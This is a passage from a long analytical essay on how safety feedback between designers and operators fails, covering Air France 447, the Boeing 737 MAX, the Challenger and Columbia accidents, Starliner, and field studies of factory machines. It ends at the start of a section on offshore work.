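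Safe landings are also weak evidence when there are few of them. Suppose one crew in thirty would lose control after losing its speed readings. The chance that thirty such incidents would all end safely is (29/30)^30, or 36 per cent. An engineer who read thirty reports of safe landings could easily conclude that the failure was only a nuisance. To find out more, the engineer would have to ask what each crew did in the first minute, because incident reports usually focus on the equipment.

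On 27 April 2009 Air France decided to replace the probes on its long-haul Airbus fleet with a newer model. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old ones. At the end of August EASA ordered airlines to replace the old model. Air France took about a year to get from its first reports to a delivery of parts, which is quick compared with the nuclear cases. However, the new probes addressed only the ice, so a crew that lost its speed readings for another reason would have been no better prepared.

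The feedback loop therefore failed in two ways. The engineers correctly interpreted what the reports showed about the probes, but the correction came a few weeks late. They did not consider what the reports implied about pilots, so no decision was made about that problem.

The BEA concluded that the failure messages on the A330's screen had not helped the crew link what they saw to the right procedure, and it asked EASA to study a dedicated warning. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the file on that recommendation closed in February 2019, nearly ten years after the crash, with the response rated "partially adequate".

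#### Two verdicts on the same evidence

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, notes that the companies were still civilly liable. The court accepted that they had made mistakes but did not find it proven that those mistakes caused the crash.

After a full retrial, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. She thought the companies could have prevented the crash if they had fully grasped how serious the failure was.

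Prosecutors had argued that Airbus underestimated the danger and did not give airlines the information they needed to handle it, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). To Vima's *Ένοχες για ανθρωποκτονία Airbus και Air France 17 χρόνια μετά* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, adds that they accused the companies of poor training and of failing to follow up earlier incidents. Airbus blamed erratic decisions by the crew. Air France pointed out that courts had already dismissed its criminal liability twice. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, which considers points of law and does not rehear the evidence.

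The acquittal and the conviction depended on whether the companies' omissions caused what the pilots did. An engineer doesn't need to settle that question, because if several crews have failed to follow a procedure, the design should no longer rely on it, whoever is to blame.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests showed that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the actual angle was normal.

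Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after they stopped. To end the cycle, they had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches. Boeing assumed they would, because pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses to an MCAS fault. In a simulator, engineers made the stabiliser move as it would during the fault. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavy and corrected the problem. On this basis Boeing classed the fault as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" for failures that add to the crew's workload or reduce control.

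But the engineers had not simulated the failed sensor. In the real aircraft, a bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to find, among several problems, the one that the test pilots had faced in isolation and with clear symptoms.

#### How MCAS grew

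Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds but extended it to low speeds during development, and in March 2016 revised it to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The largest movement MCAS could command at one time rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had pilots test the change in a simulator and kept the "major" classification.

With the larger limit, the pilots' reaction time mattered much more. MCAS took about ten seconds to move the stabiliser through 2.5 degrees, or a quarter of a degree each second. Boeing expected pilots to respond within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved one degree. A crew that took ten seconds had the full 2.5 degrees to undo. Under the original limit, a movement at the same speed would have stopped after about two and a half seconds, and a slow crew would have faced the same 0.6 degrees as a quick one. (The comparison is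 rough, because a degree of movement has more effect at high speed.)

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch the error. After the crashes, it commissioned experts from several countries and from NASA to write the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that MCAS was never evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, Reuters reported. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. Boeing employees did some of the approval work on the FAA's behalf, and AIN's *Review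 Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that they faced "undue pressures" from the company.

MCAS was made more powerful in stages, and the people checking it saw only parts of it at a time. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, except that it happened during design, before the aircraft entered service.

#### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to stop it. They cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely.

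The captain recorded in the maintenance log the warnings he had seen, but did not mention that the stabiliser had moved by itself or that the crew had used the cut-out switches. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considers this an important omission because the next crew could have used the information. Nobody had told the captain about MCAS, so he could hardly have known which of the night's events mattered most. The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered all but the last few of these movements before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

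#### 132 days

From this point the feedback loop worked quickly. Within days investigators had the flight data, and Boeing and the FAA understood that a bad sensor had triggered MCAS. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Boeing began rewriting the MCAS software.

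The directive was an interim measure and didn't name MCAS. In it, the FAA reminded pilots to recognise the fault and use the switches, although the crash had just cast doubt on the assumption that they would.

Boeing and the FAA had reasons to rely on the directive. The assumptions about pilots came from the FAA's own guidance, and Boeing used them for every model it made. The procedure had worked on the flight from Denpasar, and crews who had read the directive would know much more than the Lion Air crews had. The Lion Air crash had also raised questions about the airline, because it had a poor safety record and a mechanic had fitted the faulty sensor the day before.

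In December 2018 FAA engineers also estimated that, without a change to the software, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Critics have often quoted this figure, which covers thousands of aircraft over several decades. If the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft and each flew for 30 years, it would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, and 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were in service, so the 132 days between the two crashes amount to 108 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash in that time would be about 1 per cent. With an estimate that low, officials could believe that they had time to finish the software.

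The FAA's estimate of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years was itself weak. Before the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX had been in service for 17 months with no more than about 250 aircraft, so the fleet had flown at most 354 aircraft-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a crash in that time was under 4 per cent. Either the airline had been very unlucky or the true rate was much higher. One crash isn't enough to tell which, but a regulator that has to act before a second one should give the worse explanation considerable weight. Pilots had by then met the fault on two known flights, one of which crashed and one on which a third pilot helped the crew.

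Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after Lion Air 610, and killed 157 people. The directive had reached its pilots at least in part, but it did not prevent the crash. They discussed the cut-out switches and, according to the flight data, used them within minutes of take-off. By then the stabiliser had pushed the nose well down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, power to the stabiliser's motor seems to have come back on, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

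### Pilots as part of the design

Both Airbus and Boeing relied on pilots to correct a technical failure quickly. All designers have to assume something about pilots, because aircraft need help from their crews. The problem is how this assumption affects the rest of the design.

An aircraft maker assesses how severe a failure would be, and this assessment determines how much protection the design must have. If the maker assumes that pilots will respond well, it rates the failure as mild, and less backup equipment, less prominent warnings and less training are required. Pilots then face the failure less prepared than if the maker had doubted their response. The error is hard for the assessors to spot because each step follows the rules.

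The NTSB found that the crews of all three 737 MAX flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from the way Boeing had assumed. It did not conclude that they were bad pilots, and the House committee's figures show that the captains of the two flights that crashed had each flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Several alerts at once can narrow a person's attention, and the 737 MAX had no system for showing pilots which one to deal with first. The NTSB compared their situation with that of the Air France 447 crew, who experienced similar confusion after a different fault on a different type of aircraft.

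The FAA and the industry knew of the problem by 2002, when their joint study reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were unsatisfactory. The FAA's guidance dated from 1988 and was still in use in 2019. Under it, manufacturers could assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure without examining every alert that might accompany it. The regulator was the slowest to respond to feedback, leaving its own assumption about pilots uncorrected for 17 years after the study and for seven years after the BEA's final report on Air France 447.

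The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reassess their designs taking all the alerts into account, and to develop proper tools for checking assumptions about pilots. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to approve the aircraft and what the crews had faced. Simulator tests can narrow this gap if they use ordinary airline pilots who don't know what is about to fail. The tests will probably never close it completely, because pilots who volunteer for a simulator session expect something to go wrong.

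Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. The House committee's Democratic staff replied in their report that two crashes of a compliant aircraft prove that the regulations are flawed. A design authority's job includes noticing when an assumption that the rules allow has stopped being true, so complying with the rules is not a complete defence.

### What crossed between the companies

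| | Nimrod XV230 | Air France 447 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design assumption | Fuel will not reach the hot ducts | Crews without speed readings will follow the procedure | Pilots will quickly stop an unwanted MCAS movement |
| Contrary evidence | Rising leak rate, 1980 to 2000; burst duct, November 2004 | Lost speed readings from May 2008 | Lion Air crash, October 2018 |
| Who had it | Servicing staff, RAF, Ministry of Defence | Airlines, Airbus, EASA | Boeing and the FAA |
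| Who could act | The project team and BAE Systems | Airbus, EASA or Air France | Boeing or the FAA |
| Time before the accident | 22 months from the burst duct | About a year | 132 days before the second crash |
| Where the loop broke | Report and interpretation | Interpretation, for crews; return, for probes | Decision and return |

Dividing the work between organisations did the most harm on the Nimrod. A contract determined which leak records went to the project team, and BAE Systems had a commercial reason to present its work as finished. As the customer, the project team was supposed to be able to judge the quality of the engineering, with help from QinetiQ. Each of the three organisations seems to have relied on the others to have read the documents. More people checked this safety case than a single company would normally have used, but none of them caught the problem with hazard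 H73.

The boundary between manufacturer and airline mattered less than one might expect for Airbus and Boeing, because manufacturers have a legal duty to collect reports from airlines, and the reports arrived. Boeing learned more in the two weeks after the Lion Air crash than the Nimrod's project team learned from 20 years of fuel leaks. However, the crash killed 189 people and so got everyone's attention, and a crash produces far better data than a leak.

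The delay came afterwards, in deciding what airlines should do until the permanent remedy was ready. At that point a design authority can, roughly, let the fleet fly as before, restrict it, or ground it. EASA left the old probes in service, and the FAA left the 737 MAX in service with a new instruction. Both decisions depended on what crews would do in an emergency, which was the least certain part of the analysis. Keeping the aircraft flying was also by far the cheapest choice for the manufacturers and airlines.

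Grounding the 737 MAX in November 2018 would have been harder than it seems in hindsight, because it would have looked extreme for a fault that a crew had already overcome once. But the decision depended on how long the repair would take, which people tend to underestimate. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the Ethiopian crash, and Boeing and the FAA found further problems to correct as they worked on the software. The FAA did not let the aircraft carry passengers again until November 2020, twenty months after the grounding.

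## Spaceflight inquiries and the case for an independent technical authority

Like the FAA with the 737 MAX, NASA's managers had to decide whether to keep flying the Space Shuttle while they waited for a remedy. Twice they kept flying with a known fault that eventually destroyed a spacecraft. Challenger broke up during launch on 28 January 1986 and Columbia during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts each time.

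NASA's Space Shuttle Program ran the flights, was responsible for the budget and schedule, and decided when to relax technical requirements. The Columbia investigators proposed giving that last power to engineers with no schedule to meet. Their reasoning is the best case on record for separating design authority from operations. But they wanted to separate it from the launch schedule, which is different from separating it from the people who fly the spacecraft.

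### Challenger's seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, with a secondary ring behind the primary one. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but it repeatedly did. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the two accidents, engineers concluded after the first case that the joint could tolerate the damage. Later cases seemed to confirm their prediction, and when the damage got worse, they widened the range of damage they regarded as normal.

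In January 1985 a Shuttle flew after three nights of unprecedented cold on the launch pad. Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring and reached the secondary one, so the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realised they needed better data on how cold affected the O-rings, but the work was repeatedly delayed because the secondary O-ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system, although engineers were still working on a permanent repair.

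The day before that launch, the forecast temperature was lower than any the engineers had experience with. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay, and its engineers proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53 °F (12 °C). Thirty-four people at three sites argued about the recommendation by telephone for two and a half hours. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Thiokol whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers broke off to confer, voted without their engineers, and withdrew the recommendation.

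Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, was sure that cold made the seals worse but had no figures to show by how much, largely because NASA had already decided that the problem was too minor to justify the testing. The engineers at the meeting also had to show that the launch was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

Technicians recovered the boosters and inspected the joints after each flight, and their findings reached people who could change the joints. The feedback loop failed at interpretation, where the people responsible for the requirement gradually weakened it.

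### How a departure becomes normal

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger decision, and the Columbia investigators consulted her. In her account, deviance can become normal without anyone breaking a rule. A part behaves in a way that the design doesn't allow for. Engineers study the behaviour and conclude that it is tolerable, and their conclusion passes a formal review. From then on they compare each new case with those already accepted, and no longer discuss the original requirement.

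Suppose a seal is designed to show no wear, and in the laboratory it fails at 3 mm of wear. After one flight engineers find 0.5 mm, a sixth of the way to failure, and accept it. Later they find 0.8 mm, then 1.2 mm. Each figure is only a little above the last, so reviewers can approve the next flight in good conscience each time. But the gap between the measured wear and 3 mm is a safety margin only if the engineers know what causes the wear and how bad it can get. Otherwise, the next flight might produce 4 mm.

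Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger inquiry, compared the shuttle launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this comparison relied on hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. But NASA's engineers looked at each incident separately, and several good flights usually followed a bad one.

The same managers halted launches, sometimes for months, when they recognised a danger such as faulty wiring or cracks in the supports of the Shuttle's propellant lines. Schedule pressure therefore can't explain the O-ring decisions by itself. It was harmful because it limited the time and money spent on problems that NASA had already classed as minor.

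Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, finds the theory useful but limited as a basis for assessing and managing risk. One difficulty is that engineers sometimes relax a requirement for good reasons. Indian Point's cooling-water limit rose by ten degrees, but only after Westinghouse had analysed the effects. By contrast, NASA's engineers knew what the hot gas was doing to the seals but, the Columbia investigators concluded, never understood why.

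### Columbia and the foam

The Shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423 °F (−253 °C), and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on the outside. The design specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. The designers relied on this, so they required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a 2.5-gram coin dropped from 33 centimetres.

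Columbia returned from the first Shuttle mission in 1981 needing more than 300 new tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available pictures. On average, orbiters came back with 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. As orbiters kept landing safely, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job between flights.

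Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter's nose.

| Launch | Foam lost at the left bipod ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the problem |
| January 1990 | Edge of a hole up to 28 inches across | Made small vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
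| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study and kept flying |
| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | Judged it a maintenance matter |

That makes seven losses on the 72 flights with good enough pictures of the ramp, or about one in ten. If NASA had calculated the rate before Columbia's last flight, it would have got under 4 per cent, because it knew of only four losses in 112 missions. It had missed two others and had no useful pictures of about 40 flights.

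The foam lost in October 2002 damaged one of the boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from the ramp this way. This time a committee under the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, ordered a study instead. The study was due on 5 December, after the next launch, which was planned for 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight as well. At the earlier rate of six losses in 71 flights, the chance that the ramp would shed foam on at least one of those two missions was about 16 per cent.

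NASA was then trying to launch an important section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and its schedule had no slack left. Dulac and colleagues mention that NASA gave Shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to that date.

Foam struck Columbia 82 seconds after launch. Engineers who saw it on film the next day asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, and without pictures the engineers could not prove there was any danger. A Boeing team estimated the damage with a computer model designed for objects about 400 times smaller. The team's 40-minute briefing had shrunk to a three-minute item by the time it reached the mission's managers. Linda Ham, who chaired their meetings, admitted in an email that the earlier case for flying with foam loss was "lousy". She was also due to manage launch preparations for the next mission, which a serious finding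 would have delayed. The foam had broken the leading edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered the wing when Columbia returned to Earth.

The written requirement stayed the same throughout. In 2002 the specification still strictly prohibited debris, and an inspector would have had to read the flight reviews to learn that NASA no longer expected the tank to comply.

### Who should grant a waiver

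By 2003 the Shuttle could not fly without waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items in the top categories of risk, where a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233, or 77 per cent, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The Shuttle programme controlled the waivers and also paid for the safety engineers who were supposed to check it. NASA's field centres employed these engineers, and each programme bought as much of their time as it could afford. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

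After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created an office at headquarters, but its head lacked that authority, and the safety staff still depended on the programmes for funding. Reviewers pointed out the lack of independence in 1990 and again in 1999.

The Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would own the Shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, look for trends, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

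The case for an independent technical authority holds even if managers are not reckless. Marais, like Reason, notes that performance can be seen sooner than safety. A waiver lets the manager launch this month, and any harm it might do will probably not appear on this flight. If the same person weighs the launch against the risk on every flight, that person will tend to grant the waiver. An engineer who gains nothing from an early launch can still make mistakes, but has no reason to prefer the waiver. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", according to Warwick in Flight International. Andrew Hopkins's argument for central engineering lines and the British nuclear rule of independence rest on much the same reasoning.

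The remedy fits Columbia well. An independent authority could have accepted the photographic analysts' recommendation in October 2002 and held the next launch until somebody had explained the foam loss. The remedy fits Challenger less well. Independence might have saved the crew on the night before launch, when Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait and its managers had a customer to satisfy. But in earlier years the engineers themselves had judged the seal damage acceptable. A different reporting line might not have changed their minds, though an analyst who compared all the damaged seals might have done more to persuade them.

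The Board offered three organisations as models. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, grants few waivers, and a programme manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs agreement from both the body with final authority over it and the body that checks compliance. The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies that Air Force rockets are ready to launch. Expendable rockets launched with its involvement failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

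These comparisons are only suggestive. The launch figures come from a presentation at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and military and commercial launches may differ in many other ways. The Shuttle was also an experimental vehicle, regardless of how NASA described it. Dulac and colleagues point out that NASA could not have launched it if the agency had insisted on resolving every technical uncertainty first.

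Naval Reactors is also an unusual example of separation. It is free of the pressures on a programme manager, but it is responsible for naval reactors from research and design through training and maintenance to disposal. The fleet runs the reactors day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets. Naval Reactors, the Board's best example of an independent technical authority, therefore knows a great deal about operations.

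### What NASA built

By early 2005, NASA had set up an Independent Technical Authority under its Chief Engineer. He delegated his power to "technical warrant holders", senior engineers who each had the final say on technical standards for one discipline or one system.

Nancy Leveson and colleagues analysed the new body for NASA that year, work she describes in *Engineering a Safer World*. They applied her control theory of safety to NASA itself. They started with the hazard of poor engineering and management decisions leading to an accident, and listed what NASA had to do to prevent it, such as leaving safety decisions to well-qualified engineers and giving dissenters a way to be heard. Then they traced each duty to the people responsible and asked how those people might fail. For instance, a warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver or never hear about a problem. The team found roughly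 250 such risks.

The team simulated the Shuttle programme over time to see how the risks could combine. Launch pressure, budgets, staff skills and the authority's credibility affected one another in the model, which the team ran repeatedly with different assumptions. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk down for a long period, but its influence slowly faded because success made safety look like a solved problem and money went elsewhere. In the other runs, the authority began well and then collapsed. The warrant holders lost credibility, problems piled up, and they approved more and more waivers so that the Shuttle could keep flying. The accumulated number of waivers was a late warning because it rose clearly only after the decline had set in. The number of problems awaiting investigation gave an earlier warning.

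The three-quarters figure depends on relationships and ranges that the modellers chose, so it is not a forecast. The simulation is more useful for describing how an authority could remain formally independent and still end up approving whatever it received.

Before the Shuttle returned to flight with Discovery's launch in July 2005, senior managers ruled that the risk from tank debris had fallen to "acceptable levels". Months earlier, they had dismissed the possibility that a large piece of foam might come off one particular ramp on the tank. A large piece came off that ramp two minutes into the flight, but it missed the orbiter. A critique published on SpaceRef praised the workforce but blamed leaders for making the return-to-flight effort longer and more expensive than necessary. The foam loss and the critique were early reasons for caution, but neither shows that the warrant holders had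 failed, because their role was only one of many changes and they had barely started.

NASA soon gave up the separate system of warrants. Under its new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved technical authority into the engineering organisations of its field centres, with parallel lines for safety and for crew health. Programme managers still control cost and schedule. If a decision leaves people at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the crew or their representative must consent. The centres' engineers are closer to the work than a headquarters body would be, but they work with, and have often built their careers alongside, the people whose requests they may have to refuse.

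### Losing touch

An independent engineer who neither builds nor flies the spacecraft depends on other people for information. NASA's safety staff had this problem before Columbia. According to the Board, their colleagues in committee almost always had more information and better means of analysis, so safety staff could either rubber-stamp a decision or argue at a disadvantage. Paying them from headquarters would not have corrected that. The Board also knew that separation could do harm, because it complained that system safety was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design.

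The number of waivers could also have turned independent review into a formality. To review each of the 3,233 waivers once every ten years, an authority would have to get through about 323 a year, more than one every working day, in addition to new requests. A small office would probably have signed them in batches.

The Board proposed keeping the authority in touch with the Shuttle by giving it its own technical work. If it owned the hazard reports and analysed the trends, it would know things about the Shuttle that the programme did not. Naval Reactors also takes steps to stay in touch. Its headquarters staff regularly move into field posts, its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. It expects its managers to supply criticism themselves when nobody offers a minority opinion.

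Such measures are expensive. Warwick notes that NASA's Shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40 per cent in the 1990s. The Board found that NASA had reduced its own safety staff to save money. In Leveson's simulation, the authority was most likely to lose resources when flights were going well.

### Starliner

Boeing designed and built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. Several thrusters failed in June 2024 as the capsule approached the station on its first crewed flight, and seven of eight helium manifolds in its service module leaked, according to SpaceQ. The two astronauts were supposed to spend eight days on the test flight but stayed in orbit for months. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the crew returned on a SpaceX spacecraft. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most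 serious category.

Boeing had the detailed design knowledge, and NASA had to decide whether the Starliner capsule was safe enough for its astronauts, but neither had enough data. Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner* reports that the two earlier test flights sent back data at low rates and did not store it on board. Engineers therefore could not diagnose the anomalies properly, and they accepted some without finding the cause. An independent authority could have refused to accept those anomalies, but it would have had no better data.

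The capsule also lacked the required backup for the engine burn that brings it out of orbit. SpaceQ reports that this flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. The investigators also found that overlapping roles between two NASA programmes and Boeing had made it unclear who could decide what. NASASpaceflight (2026) adds that NASA was too little involved in Boeing's work to have the insight it needed to certify the capsule, and that the propulsion system was allowed to operate outside the limits of its qualification tests.

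After problems on Starliner's first uncrewed test, Boeing had already planned to strengthen its engineering board's authority, and NASA had promised to re-examine hazard reports and check Boeing's software more thoroughly.

NASA had technical authorities throughout this period, but they did not prevent Starliner's crewed launch. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry its crews sometimes overrode technical concerns. In a letter to staff quoted by The Space Review, the administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". Even a technical authority that is free of one programme's deadlines can belong to an agency that badly wants the spacecraft to succeed. However, the decision to bring Starliner home without its crew shows that the doubters could prevail once the danger was clear.

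Boeing's ownership of the design also limits what anyone else can learn from the flight. The Space Review found that much of the published report's account of the thruster failures and helium leaks was blacked out. Isaacman said NASA had removed only what the law required or Boeing had directed.

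## Field studies of designers and operators at work

Starliner's engineers could not diagnose some faults because the test flights had sent back too little data. In factories and on oil platforms, engineers can telephone the people who use their equipment and still fail to find out what is wrong. Inquiries seldom reveal this problem because investigators work mostly from written records. Researchers have learned more by interviewing engineers and operators about everyday faults and by comparing dozens of smaller accidents.

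### Two machines and 27 problems

Marcie Tyre and Eric von Hippel, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied two new machines that a large electronics manufacturer had built for its own factories. One measured dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. The engineers who designed the machines worked in laboratories and remained responsible for fixing the machines after installation, so each engineer was something like a small design authority. Each trip between laboratory and factory took two to three hours by car.

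The sample was 27 problems that users had noticed in the factory and engineers had since diagnosed. The researchers interviewed the main user and the main engineer of each machine, first separately and then together, and checked the interviewees' memories against logbooks and plant records.

Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that engineers had to go to the factory for all but six of the problems studied, and usually had to return to the laboratory afterwards. The engineers moved between the two 61 times in all, and 40 per cent of the problems took three or more moves. An engineer understood the problem without inspecting anything directly in only two cases.

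One problem was that the placing machine slowly began to put components in the wrong positions. The engineer questioned the users by telephone and concluded that they were programming the machine wrongly. They assured him that they were following his instructions, and the investigation stalled. When he finally went to the factory, he saw immediately that two screws on the camera head had come loose.

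The users could easily have checked the screws if the engineer had asked, but he had sealed them with an adhesive and assumed they were tight. The users may well have looked at the screws, but the machine was new to them and they had no reason to connect a camera fitting with misplaced parts. They noticed errors of a thousandth of an inch in the finished boards and thought they were describing the fault precisely when they said the machine was "not placing right", but to the engineer that fault could have hundreds of causes.

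Only eight of the engineers' 61 visits involved a discussion in which the participants worked out ideas together, and six of those discussions were with colleagues at the laboratory. On the other visits, the engineers mostly ran tests, watched the machine or took it apart. The researchers did not count simple requests or statements of fact as discussion, so these figures understate how much the engineers depended on users, who also ran the machines for them and judged the results.

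One visit was often not enough to find a fault. When the measuring machine's readings began to drift, the engineer had to move her investigation between factory and laboratory seven times before she traced the problem to a worn coupling. The coupling had been there on her first visit, and she knew how to recognise wear, but she needed the laboratory results before she thought to check it.

The study is limited to two machines at one company and relies on people's memories. It misses problems that nobody noticed or diagnosed, which are the ones that would most worry a design authority responsible for safety. It also had no comparison group of engineers who made no visits, so it is unclear how many faults the engineers would eventually have solved by telephone. They could probably have avoided some of the driving with live video and better machine logs, although someone would still have had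 to think of pointing the camera at the screws.

### What the factory staff never mentioned

In an earlier paper on the same machines, *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) asked why the designers had not foreseen the problems. Five of the 27 were already known when the machines were installed. The other 22 surprised both the designers and the users.

One surprise was that the placing machine's camera sometimes failed on the factory's light yellow circuit boards. The camera had to pick out metal patterns against the colour of the board, and the sample boards that the factory sent the engineers during development happened to be green. The factory staff had always known that the colour varied, but they had not mentioned it because they didn't know that the designers would be interested. The designers had not asked because every board they had seen was green.

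It is hard to blame the engineers or the operators. A circuit board has a colour, weight, shape, flexibility and chemical composition, and the colour became important only when the engineers chose a camera that did not work with yellow boards. Engineers often change their plans during development, so the facts they need from the factory change too. Operators who tried to report everything that might matter would overwhelm the designers with detail.

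Samples are a weak substitute for asking about the range. Suppose one board in ten is yellow, the rest are green, and the factory picks five at random. The chance that all five are green is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. With twenty boards it is still 12 per cent, and it would be higher if all twenty came from the same batch.

The researchers sorted the 22 surprises by where the crucial information had been while the engineers were designing the machines.

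| Where the information was | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 5 | Some boards were yellow |
| Known to the designers, who did not use it | 10 | The factory put components on solder paste |
| It did not exist until users had worked with the machine | 5 | Operators wanted an easier way to adjust a component's position |
| It did not exist until other engineers changed something | 2 | A thinner film on the boards upset the measuring laser |

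Fewer than a quarter of the surprises, those in the first row, arose from unreported knowledge. In twice as many cases, the designers already had the information. They knew, for example, that the factory used solder paste, but they tested the placing machine with adhesive tape because using solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways off the mounds of paste. Since the designers already knew about the paste, a more realistic test would have helped them, but a fuller report from the factory would not. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS were also unrealistic, because they left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

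The last seven surprises could not have appeared in any design-stage report. Some months after the measuring machine was installed, engineers working on another part of the process made the plastic film on the boards slightly thinner so that a chemical used in soldering would spread more evenly. The machine's readings became unreliable because more of its laser light passed through the film and bounced off metal inside the board. Even a duty to report planned changes, such as the one ONR wants for nuclear operators, would catch this kind of change only if somebody suspected that the film could affect the laser.

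Most of the mismatches present from the start came to light within a month of installation because they interrupted the factory's production. Requests based on users' experience came later. A design authority might therefore send its engineers to a new installation most often in the first few weeks, but a false assumption about an emergency system can stay hidden for years because nobody uses the system in earnest.

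### What people took for granted offshore

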